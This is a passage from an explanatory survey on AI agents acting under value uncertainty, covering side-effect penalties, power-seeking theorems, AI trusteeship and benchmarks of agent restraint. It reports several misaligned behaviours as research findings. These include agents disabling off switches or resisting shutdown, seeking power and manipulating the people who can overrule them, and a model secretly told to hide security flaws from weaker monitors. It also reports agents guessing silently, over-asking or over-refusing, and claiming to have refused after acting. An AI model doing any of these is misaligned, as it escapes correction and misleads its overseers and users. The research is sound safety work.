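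Imitation may also be too weak to prevent disasters. If human experts would fail to stop an engineered pandemic, a faithful imitator would probably fail too. A quantilizer can do only somewhat better, because the limit that makes it safe also restricts how much more often than the experts it can choose a good plan. If one expert in a million would choose a plan that stops the pandemic, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose it at most one time in 10,000. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that imitators usually outdo people only by working faster and more consistently. It suggests that they probably can't compete with other kinds of AI in the long run, but could serve as research assistants while people look for a better method.

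### Imitating careful deliberation

Many of these objections concern ordinary human conduct, but an AI could instead imitate people thinking carefully. In the disease case, it would predict what a varied group of doctors, patients, philosophers and officials would decide after discussing all the evidence for a year. That group would probably make fewer mistakes than a hurried official. It could also consider powers that nobody had used before, and it might well decide that the AI should offer the temporary treatment and hold a public consultation. If the AI could work through such a discussion in an hour, patients would not have to wait a year for the decision.

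*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that a system could predict what people who might exist under other conditions would say, and so give answers that nobody in its training data could have given. It still couldn't do more than some conceivable human could.

The AI would have few examples to learn from, because people have rarely spent a year deliberating about a decision of this kind. Errors can also build up over a long chain of reasoning. At an error rate of one in 1,000 steps, the *T*²ε limit for a 1,000-step discussion is 1,000 errors, so it doesn't rule out a discussion that goes wrong almost from the start. The verdict on the cure could also depend on who the designers included in the group.

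People could test the AI's predictions by holding real deliberations on smaller questions and comparing the results. But even if the AI predicted those results well, it might not predict what people would decide about a permanent change in human heredity. To check that prediction, people would have to hold the year-long discussion themselves, and patients would still have to wait for it.

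## Can an agent be built to keep options open?

While people hold that discussion, the AI still acts on provisional values that may be wrong. It would do less damage if it avoided actions that close off options. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot with a badly written reward function. If the robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can correct the function and lose little, but if it breaks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody can yet tell it what that goal is.

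One way to build an agent that keeps options open is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it closes them off. Unlike quasi-option value, the penalty doesn't depend on what the agent expects to learn, so it can also restrain an agent that is sure of the wrong goal.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

The simplest penalty applies whenever the agent can no longer get back to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that this penalty is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after that it has no reason to avoid other irreversible acts. They propose relative reachability instead:

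$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the present state, *s′*ₜ is a baseline (such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing), and *S* is the set of all states. *R*(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*. It equals γⁿ if the agent needs *n* steps and 0 if it can never get there.

Suppose a room has three vases, each either whole or broken, which makes eight possible arrangements. If we ignore travel time, breaking one vase puts four arrangements out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 0.875. The simplest penalty would be 1 in both cases.

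Krakovna and colleagues tested this on small grids. In one, a box blocked the agent's way, and taking the shortest route meant pushing the box permanently into a corner. A slightly longer route left the box movable, but neither route let the agent restore the exact starting arrangement. Agents with the simplest penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability took the longer route.

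### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of auxiliary goals in place of states. These goals aren't the agent's task and needn't include what people really want. In its averaged form, the agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

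where *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way, and has two auxiliary goals. These are invented scores, treating each route as a single action:

| Action | Ability to put flowers in the vase | Ability to switch on a lamp | Average change | Task reward |
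|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Walk round it | 7.8 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

With λ at 0.5, walking through the vase scores 5 − 2.1 = 2.9 and walking round it scores 4.5 − 0.1 = 4.4, so the robot walks round. It would break the vase if λ were below 0.125 and stand still if λ were above 22.5.

Moving closer to the lamp counts against the robot even though the move makes the lamp easier to reach. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that escapes being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from disabling its off switch.

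They tested several versions on five grids, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals for the attainable utility agents. The table shows which agents behaved as the designers wanted:

| Agent | Keeps a crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch working | Doesn't put a rescued vase back in danger | Doesn't block a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
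| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, compared with skipping the latest action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

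The baseline and the penalty for gains seem to matter more than the use of goals instead of states. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same baseline and penalty. The random goals still worked surprisingly well. Five were enough in the crate test, probably because an action that ruins one goal often ruins many others.

### Leaving room for the next task

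*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar rule from the idea that people may later give the agent another task. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete a future task, which is to reach a state chosen at random from all those somebody might ask it to reach.

On its own, this reward makes the agent meddle. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner. Once the diner eats the sushi, it can't be used in any future task, so the agent takes it off the belt. To prevent this, the method compares the agent with an imaginary one that does nothing during the present task. The agent gets no credit for a task that the imaginary agent could not complete, and no extra credit for completing a task faster than the imaginary agent would. In a world without chance events, this produces the same incentives as relative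 reachability.

The agent without this comparison took the sushi every time when the calculation was exact. The agent with the comparison never took it, and also collected two coins without pushing either of two boxes into an irreversible position. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state pushed both boxes into such positions, because collecting a coin had made a return impossible. The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. A neural network that approximated it averaged about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

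### From small grids to SafeLife

*Conservative Agency* used worlds with dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned reward for growing or removing certain cells. Fragile green patterns did not affect its reward, and the researchers measured how much the agent disturbed them.

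The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. Making that number high became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then trained on its real task with the penalty.

On the easiest building task, the penalized agent caused 28% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty and earned more reward. On a task with cells that appeared at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 11% more reward. The results were weaker on a removal task, where it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects, and on a harder building task, where it caused 63% as many and earned less reward.

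A cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start, prevented more damage on those last two tasks, where little changed by itself. But when cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned nothing. As Turner and colleagues raised λ, the weight on the attainable utility agent's penalty, that agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

### Adjusting the weight during use

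Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents and let experience set its weight. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each action the agent proposes. The penalty adds up how far these scores differ from their scores for a safe fallback, such as handing the decision to someone else. After each decision, the weight changes by

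$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

where ℓₜ is the harm done, from 0 to 1, α is the average harm that the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, one complete failure raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless decision lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless decisions cancel one failure. Overman and Bayati prove that average harm over *T* decisions is at most

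$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}$$

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the fallback. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it assumes that the fallback is harmless and that somebody observes the harm after each decision.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and half the time they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, each seeing only four random files from the project. Always using the most thorough patch solved 29% of the problems but let through a flaw in 55% of cases. Always using the quickest patch solved 12% and let through none. With a 5% target, the method let through flaws in exactly 5% of cases and solved 14.3%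 of the problems. With a 25% target, it let through flaws in 21% of cases and solved 19.7%.

Overman and Bayati also tested the method against a fixed weight in a grid where the risk of harming wildlife rose and fell with the seasons. Both agents did harm on about 23% of steps, but the agent with the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, while the agent with the fixed weight earned 62. In winter, when there was little wildlife to harm, the agent with the fixed weight once waited 33 steps in a row.

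This is an improvement for frequent decisions where occasional mistakes are tolerable. It is much less useful for a permanent change to human heredity, because the weight rises only after harm has happened, and a long run of harmless decisions lowers it again. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

The early grid experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because no agent can calculate how reachable each state of the real world is. Recent work instead evaluates the individual actions an agent takes through software. *POLAR* (2026) scores each action on whether somebody could undo it or make up for it, and blocks actions with low scores. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes labeling every tool to show whether its actions can be undone or made up for. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better language model can't reduce the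 loss from an irreversible action, so designers should change the tools or delay the irreversible steps.

### What counts as doing nothing?

Each of these penalties needs a default for comparison, and inaction is not always a safe one. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) point out that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash it is compared with is already worse. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes choosing a safe default for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

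This problem arises in the disease case as soon as the AI starts offering the temporary treatment. If "doing nothing" means stopping it, continuing the treatment counts as a large impact and letting the patients relapse counts as none.

Comparing the world with one where the AI never acted creates a different problem, because it can lead the AI to undo the good it has done. In the vase test, the agent took a vase off a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent. An AI that had cured a disease would likewise have a reason to bring the disease back.

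Comparing each action only with skipping that action removes this incentive, but also the agent's reason to prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the robot does nothing more, so the broken vase counts as the default outcome and the robot gains nothing by closing the door.

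In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues suggested keeping the first comparison and rewarding the agent for as long as the task's result lasts, so that it has no reason to undo the result. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, since it keeps earning reward after finishing the task. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change can itself be harmful, because people may have made plans that depend on the change.

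### Late harm, gradual harm and harm of the wrong kind

A vase dropped from a tall building is still whole one step later, so the agent has to predict the effects of its actions further ahead than that. How far ahead it looks can greatly change the penalty. In the off-switch test, suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with the discount factor γ at 0.996. Disabling the switch now makes this goal worth 250. Doing nothing for one step makes it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is 1. If the agent instead compares the two outcomes after the shutdown would have happened, the penalty is about 250.

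Harm can also build up through small steps. With ten vases in the room, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the first but less than 0.001 for breaking the tenth, because the earlier breakages have already made most arrangements unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which would require learning what people care about. A rule that blocks only large single losses has a similar weakness. If the rule allows any action that removes less than 1% of the agent's remaining options, 100 actions that each remove 0.9% leave the agent with about 40% of its original options.

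A very capable AI would also foresee enormous consequences from trivial acts. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic world almost every action changes the future a great deal, so a high weight on the penalty stops the agent from acting, while a low weight allows real damage. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its work will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, that shift would be a much larger side effect than killing everyone. A useful penalty therefore has to reflect what people value, although it may need less detail than a full account of their values.

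*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that these penalties also protect the agent's own options, which may not be the ones that matter to people.

### Would a sovereign ever do anything important?

A penalty strong enough to stop a sovereign from making a terrible mistake could also stop it from ending a disease, preventing a war or settling another planet, because each of these would change what almost everyone can do. In *Conservative Agency*, agents with a penalty weight above 1 never reached their goal, because reaching it ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable.

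The restriction need not be permanent. If the penalty rules out an action, the AI can look for evidence that the action is acceptable or ask people for permission. In the disease case, a permanent change that people would endorse was worth 10 points. If making it without permission carries a penalty of 12, even an AI that is certain people would endorse the change would score −2 by acting alone, so it leaves things as they are. If permission removes the penalty, an AI that is 80% sure of endorsement can expect 8 points from a reliable consultation, so it asks.

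The penalty has an advantage over relying on uncertainty alone, because it makes the AI ask no matter how long the answer takes. Without the penalty, an AI that was 99% sure would go ahead if a perfect answer took more than about ten weeks.

But the AI also has a reason to get permission in the quickest way, which may be a one-sided campaign. Someone other than the AI should therefore run the consultation and decide whether to lift the restriction.

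A penalty of 12 would also fail if the AI came to value the change at 1,000 points. Designers could instead ban the AI from making any irreversible change without permission, but it might then have to wait for an answer while an engineered pandemic spread. They could give permission in advance for emergencies where almost all candidate values agree on what to do, but they would have to write these exceptions narrowly, because exceptions can go wrong in the same way as hand-written goals.

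## Why do actions that suit many different values look like gaining power?

An AI that may not make irreversible changes without permission can still prepare for the day it gets permission. Suppose the AI in the disease case could first take control of the factories that make medicines. On the health view, this would let it treat more patients. On the choice view, it could offer people more kinds of treatment, and on the heredity view, it could stop anyone else from releasing a permanent cure. Suppose this control adds 2 points to the score of every act under every view. The earlier decision rules disagreed about which treatment to offer, but they would all now have the AI take the factories first.

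Taking the factories is better under every candidate set of values, so the AI can choose it without exact probabilities for the candidates or a common unit for comparing them. Money, computing power, knowledge and freedom from interference are likewise useful for almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. An AI that looks for actions that are good under most of its candidate values may therefore end up gaining power, even though its approach sounds cautious.

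### A dead end and a hub

Suppose a traveller can take one of two roads. One leads to a single end state, and the other leads to a hub from which the traveller can reach any of three more. We draw a value between 0 and 1 for each of the four end states, independently and with every number equally likely. The best of the four then lies beyond the hub three times in four. Which road the traveller takes depends on what it knows:

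| What the traveller knows about its values | Which road it takes |
|---|---|
| It knows them from the start | The hub, three times in four |
| It will learn them before it has to choose an end state | The hub, every time |
| It will never learn them | Either, since both are worth 0.5 on average |

In the second case, the traveller expects 0.75 from the hub (the average of the highest of three draws) and 0.5 from the dead end, so it would give up as much as 0.25 to reach the hub. In the third case, it would have to pick an end state blindly, so the extra options are worth nothing. As with quasi-option value, an uncertain agent gains from more options only if it expects to learn something before choosing among them.

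### Turner's definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general theorems about choices like this one. They define the power of a state *s* as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and *V\**ᵣ(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards if *R* is its goal. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change the fact that it is already in *s*. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. In the example, the hub has a power of 0.75 and the dead end has 0.5, for any discount factor γ.

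A different distribution, such as one that rewards only the dead end, could reverse this. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its own rearrangements. If a reward function makes the dead end the better choice, swapping the dead end's reward with that of one end state beyond the hub makes the hub better. The swap gives each reward function that favours the dead end its own partner that favours the hub, so among all the rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favour the hub as the dead end.

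This is what "most reward functions" means in the theorems. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the four end states, 18 of the 24 possible arrangements put the 4 beyond the hub. The original theorems guarantee only that the larger set of options comes out best in at least half of the arrangements, counting ties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises that fraction to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in a small example.

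Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. An agent that cares about its average reward over the long run does better under most reward functions if it avoids such a state. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The count gives every arrangement equal weight, so it isn't an estimate of which rewards designers will choose. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify good rewards. The theorems also assume that the world is finite, that the agent can observe all of it and acts perfectly, and that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

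### Random goals and uncertain agents

The probabilities in these theorems mostly describe the uncertainty of an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal, while the agent, like the first traveller, does know it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the theorems with the agent's own beliefs about its rewards in place of the observer's. But an agent unsure of its goal can't follow the best policy for that goal until it learns what the goal is. The theorems therefore apply to an uncertain agent only if, like the second traveller, it expects to learn its goal in time.

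Power can be more attractive to a value learner than to an agent with a known goal, because the value learner expects to learn more about its goal. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path keeps three end states within reach and the other keeps only two of them. With rewards drawn as before, the first path leads to a power of 3/4 and the second to a power of 2/3. An agent that knows its goal takes the second path two times in three, because it is the shorter route to the two end states that both paths can reach. A patient agent that will learn its goal just after the fork always takes the first path.

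So uncertainty about values does not protect against power-seeking while the agent is still learning. Once it has finished learning, an agent like Dewey's in effect has a fixed goal, which may or may not favour gaining power.

### Would such an agent really seize power?

Power can be useful without being worth what it takes to get it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he values the time he would spend earning it more than he values the money. Thorstad would also find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law. To conclude that AIs will disempower humanity, we would have to show that they want power enough to accept humanity's disempowerment.

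Gallow asks what a superintelligence called Sia would do if its desires were random. He finds that Sia would lean towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. For example, suppose Sia can either keep its desires and pick one of two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it pick the first prize. If we draw the values of these three results independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

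But an action that leads to more choices can also make Sia less likely to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying and, if it survives, face the same choice again. All else equal, a Sia with random values would probably play, because playing leads to more choices. Gallow adds that getting rid of people might leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force it to make decisions.

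The results also depend on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If we turn the traveller's dead end into ten such states and draw a separate value for each, a random traveller goes there ten times in 13. Either designers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible AI would see that the ten states are much the same, so their number would matter little. An uncertain value learner should also see that having ten states is worth hardly more than having one if its candidates give them all nearly equal scores.

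Thorstad doubts, more generally, that we can learn much about any real agent by counting rearrangements of its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think those numbers could easily have been reversed. Training might make harmful values similarly unlikely in an AI, and he thinks the AI would need far less than perfect moral learning to avoid disempowering humanity. This is a reasonable reply to an argument from random goals, but it is less reassuring about an AI that acts before its moral learning is finished.

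Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the idea. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. Gathering free information counts as gaining power in this sense, by the same reasoning as in Good's theorem. A value learner that studies people is therefore gaining a mild form of power.

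Most real choices give an agent some options and take away others, so there may be no general answer to which position has more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the others perfect prefers the first position, because it can make sure of a perfect outcome. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and the others worthless prefers the second, because its chance of the perfect outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

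Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would have reason to seize such power, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a lot to get it. The opportunity may never arise in a world of many competing powers, but a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else might get one. The critics' arguments are therefore weakest in this most dangerous case.

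### Whose options stay open?

In the theorems, the agent keeps its own options open. An AI could do this by holding the only copy of the recipe for the permanent cure. It could still release or withhold the cure, while people could do neither. If it published the recipe, people would gain those options, but the AI could not take them back, and someone might use the recipe to change everyone's descendants.

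Attainable utility preservation also measures the agent's abilities. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead proposes making people's power the AI's objective.

Earlier work used empowerment, a measure of how much a person's choice of actions can determine what happens next. In a world without chance events, it is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Empowerment is hard to compute exactly. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), Du and colleagues (2020) instead measured how much the end states vary under random actions, and Myers and colleagues (2024) estimated empowerment from a learned representation of states.

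Neither version looks at whether people can achieve particular goals. Heitzig and Potham therefore start from a wide list of goals a person might have, and define the person's power, in bits, as

$$I=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g^{\,2}$$

where *C*₉ is the person's chance of achieving goal *g*, with later success counting for less. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each over a different pair of outcomes, has 0 bits, because four chances of 1/2 give a sum of 1. The AI has a reason to make people's choices reliable as well as numerous.

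To combine different people's power, the AI uses a formula that favours those who have least. In its simplest form, it is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-I_h}$$

where *I*ₕ is the power of person *h*. Two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1. If one of them drops to 1 bit, which is like going from four certain options to two, the total stays below 1 no matter how powerful the other becomes.

This approach doesn't require the AI to work out what anyone actually wants, so it avoids the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. It does require a model of how people would act if they had a given goal, and such models can be wrong. The list of goals also matters a great deal, because the measure weights them all equally. A free choice among 1,000 flavours of ice cream is worth about 10 bits, while a choice between stopping an AI and letting it run is worth 1 bit if nothing else on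 the list depends on it. The AI might therefore count it as a gain if people lost the off switch and got the ice cream.

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to accept correction and to protect people and itself from disempowerment. These aims can conflict. If people have come to rely on the AI, pausing it would reduce what they can do, so it would have a reason to resist for their sake.

### Holding power in trust

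An AI might propose to hold power the way a trustee manages a child's property, and hand it over once people know what they want. The case for this is strongest when waiting is dangerous, when somebody else would otherwise do something irreversible, and when nearly all candidate values support the same use of the power. Stopping an engineered pandemic could meet all three conditions. As with any delay, the AI must also have a realistic chance of learning more.

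Suppose that people who keep control face a 10% chance of a disaster that permanently ends their ability to choose, and that putting an AI in charge as their trustee would cut this to 1%. Let *q* be the chance that, if there is no disaster, the AI never gives the power back. The arrangement improves people's chances of ending up with the ability to choose only if 0.99 × (1 − *q*) is more than 0.90, so *q* must be below about 9%. But the AI would estimate *q* using the same candidate values and model of people, which may be mistaken, so it could be confident that it was a good trustee while badly underestimating the risk that it would keep power.

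A court can remove a dishonest human trustee, but an AI with near-absolute power could prevent people from removing it. The plan relies on people to correct the AI's values during the trust, yet giving the AI that much power may leave them unable to do so. An AI that thinks it has finished learning human values also loses its reason to defer to people, so when the date for returning power arrives, it could conclude that they would be better off if it stayed in charge.

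Even an AI that cares about people's welfare might seek power. *The Veto Variable* points out that such an AI has no reason to destroy humanity but may still have a reason to manage the few people who can overrule it. If 100 officials hold the override in a population of 8 billion, they make up one in 80 million people, so a goal of maximizing total welfare would give the AI very little reason not to manipulate them. People's authority could then remain "intact in form and idle in force". The paper mentions a deliberate version of this arrangement, Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", which would have surveillance and policing powers to keep humanity safe from itself.

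The AI could often help people without taking power from them. Tarsney notes that one party's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping that one of them suggested, each has complete power over the order. Real people and AIs won't always defer like this, but an AI can learn about a disease, or help build up stocks of medicine that people control, without weakening anyone's ability to stop the AI.

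In the factory example, the AI favored taking control because no candidate value counted people's loss of control as a harm. Suppose the choice view did, so that taking the factories lost 10 points on that view and gained 2 on the others. With the original probabilities, the AI would expect to lose 1.6 points and would not take the factories. But it would take them if the probability it assigned to the choice view fell below one in six, so people's control would depend on the AI's current estimate of how much they valued it.

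Designers could instead leave the factories under human control and give the AI only as much authority as a task needs, expiring unless people renew it. They could also check whether it gives back small powers on time. But an AI loses little by returning a small power, so this would be weak evidence that it would return a large one.

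## What do today's AI agents do when a task is unclear or an action cannot be undone?

Today's AI agents are mostly language models that can use tools such as a web browser, a file system or a bank's payment service. They face only a small version of the problem of acting on unfinished knowledge, because they are unsure what one user wants, not what humanity values, and that user can usually answer a question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the company does not want its models to independently pursue the goal of benefiting humanity.

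The agent has much the same options as in the disease case. It can act on its best guess, ask, take a smaller step or stop. A payment sent to the wrong person may also be impossible to recover.

### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request. Claude should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but not more often than a simple task requires. The document lists as faults both asking needless questions and taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even at the user's request. It mostly leaves Claude to weigh these faults against each other, arguing that rigid rules fail in situations nobody foresaw.

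Under its guidelines, Claude should raise concerns before it starts a task, since an unfinished task can do more harm than a finished one. A surgeon with doubts should likewise decline an operation rather than stop halfway. If Claude thinks it should depart from what its users want, it should choose the most cautious option, such as declining to continue. Askell and Carlsmith recommend this caution because Claude often lacks context, can't always check what people tell it, and may repeat the same error across many conversations.

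A few of Claude's rules are absolute, such as never helping with a bioweapons attack. They restrict only Claude's own actions, so it can always obey all of them by refusing. This avoids Sunstein's objection that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. The drawback, which Anthropic accepts, is that Claude must not undermine legitimate human oversight even to prevent someone else's attack. Claude should respect that oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning.

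OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI's announcement of the update, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants. The model should also consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and be truthful about what it is unsure of.

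OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on inferring the user's wishes from context, while Anthropic's text is more explicit about when to ask. Both leave hard cases to the model's judgment. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its models requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

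### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Someone who asks "Who played Annie?" could mean the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous in ways like this. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When just given the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models less likely to ask, even though a passage about one film doesn't show which film the user meant.

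Su and Cardie suggest that training taught the models not to reveal ambiguity they had detected, because human raters reward answers that seem helpful. But the gap between detecting ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures imply, because several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. Part of their success therefore came from a general tendency to label questions ambiguous. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, which is old by current standards.

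More recent agents make the same mistake on longer jobs. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) uses 51 data-science tasks in which an agent has to build a program that predicts one column of a table. In one task, the agent originally had to predict how many bicycles people would hire, a number recorded in a column called "count". The researchers renamed this column "val_1", added an equally plausible "val_2", and told the agent to predict "value". Nothing in the instructions or the data showed which column was right.

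Five agents chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of these tasks, about what one would expect from guessing. In those cases, the user received a finished program that ran without errors but predicted the wrong thing. Worryingly, the agents hardly ever mentioned the guess. Even when they acknowledged the ambiguity in their working notes, they told the user about it in at most 4% of their final answers.

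In another condition, each agent could send one short question to a second model that had the answer. GPT-5.4's share of wrong columns dropped from 63% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 39% to 4%, so the agents could use the missing information once they had it.

The agents were much less reliable at judging when they needed clarification. With instructions that encouraged questions, they often asked about tasks that were already clear. Of the questions Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about clear versions of the column tasks, 88% were about style. Instructions to ask sparingly worked very well for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which asked questions on 94% of the ambiguous column tasks and none of the clear ones. But under the same instructions, GPT-5.4 never asked a question in a second set of tasks, where the researchers had removed the description of how they would score the result. Stoisser and colleagues found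 no combination of model and instructions that worked well on both sets.

### Knowing when not to act

An agent that refuses everything never does anything irreversible, so a fair test of restraint must also check that the agent acts when it should. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated offices, banks, travel agencies and similar settings. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead with the second. The change might remove a necessary detail, make two instructions contradict each other, break a tool, or reveal a risk halfway through. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first task and declines or asks for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act has an expected score of at most 25%.

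Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of the pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have held back. Only Opus 4.7 did better at holding back than at acting.

Agents were best at noticing that they lacked a suitable tool and worst at noticing that two pieces of evidence conflicted, where they passed 28% of pairs. In one such task, a file was labeled as the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but the official register listed the 2025 version as approved.

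The agents showed no sign of taking the extra care that irreversible steps call for. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of the tasks that only required a report. Their refusal rates for the two kinds of task differed by about one percentage point.

Liu and colleagues also looked at how agents failed when they should have held back. In 19.7% of all such runs, the agent went ahead and told the user nothing was wrong. In 17.8%, it held back without explaining why, which does no damage but leaves the user waiting. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have refused. This last failure is especially bad because the user has no reason to look for the damage.

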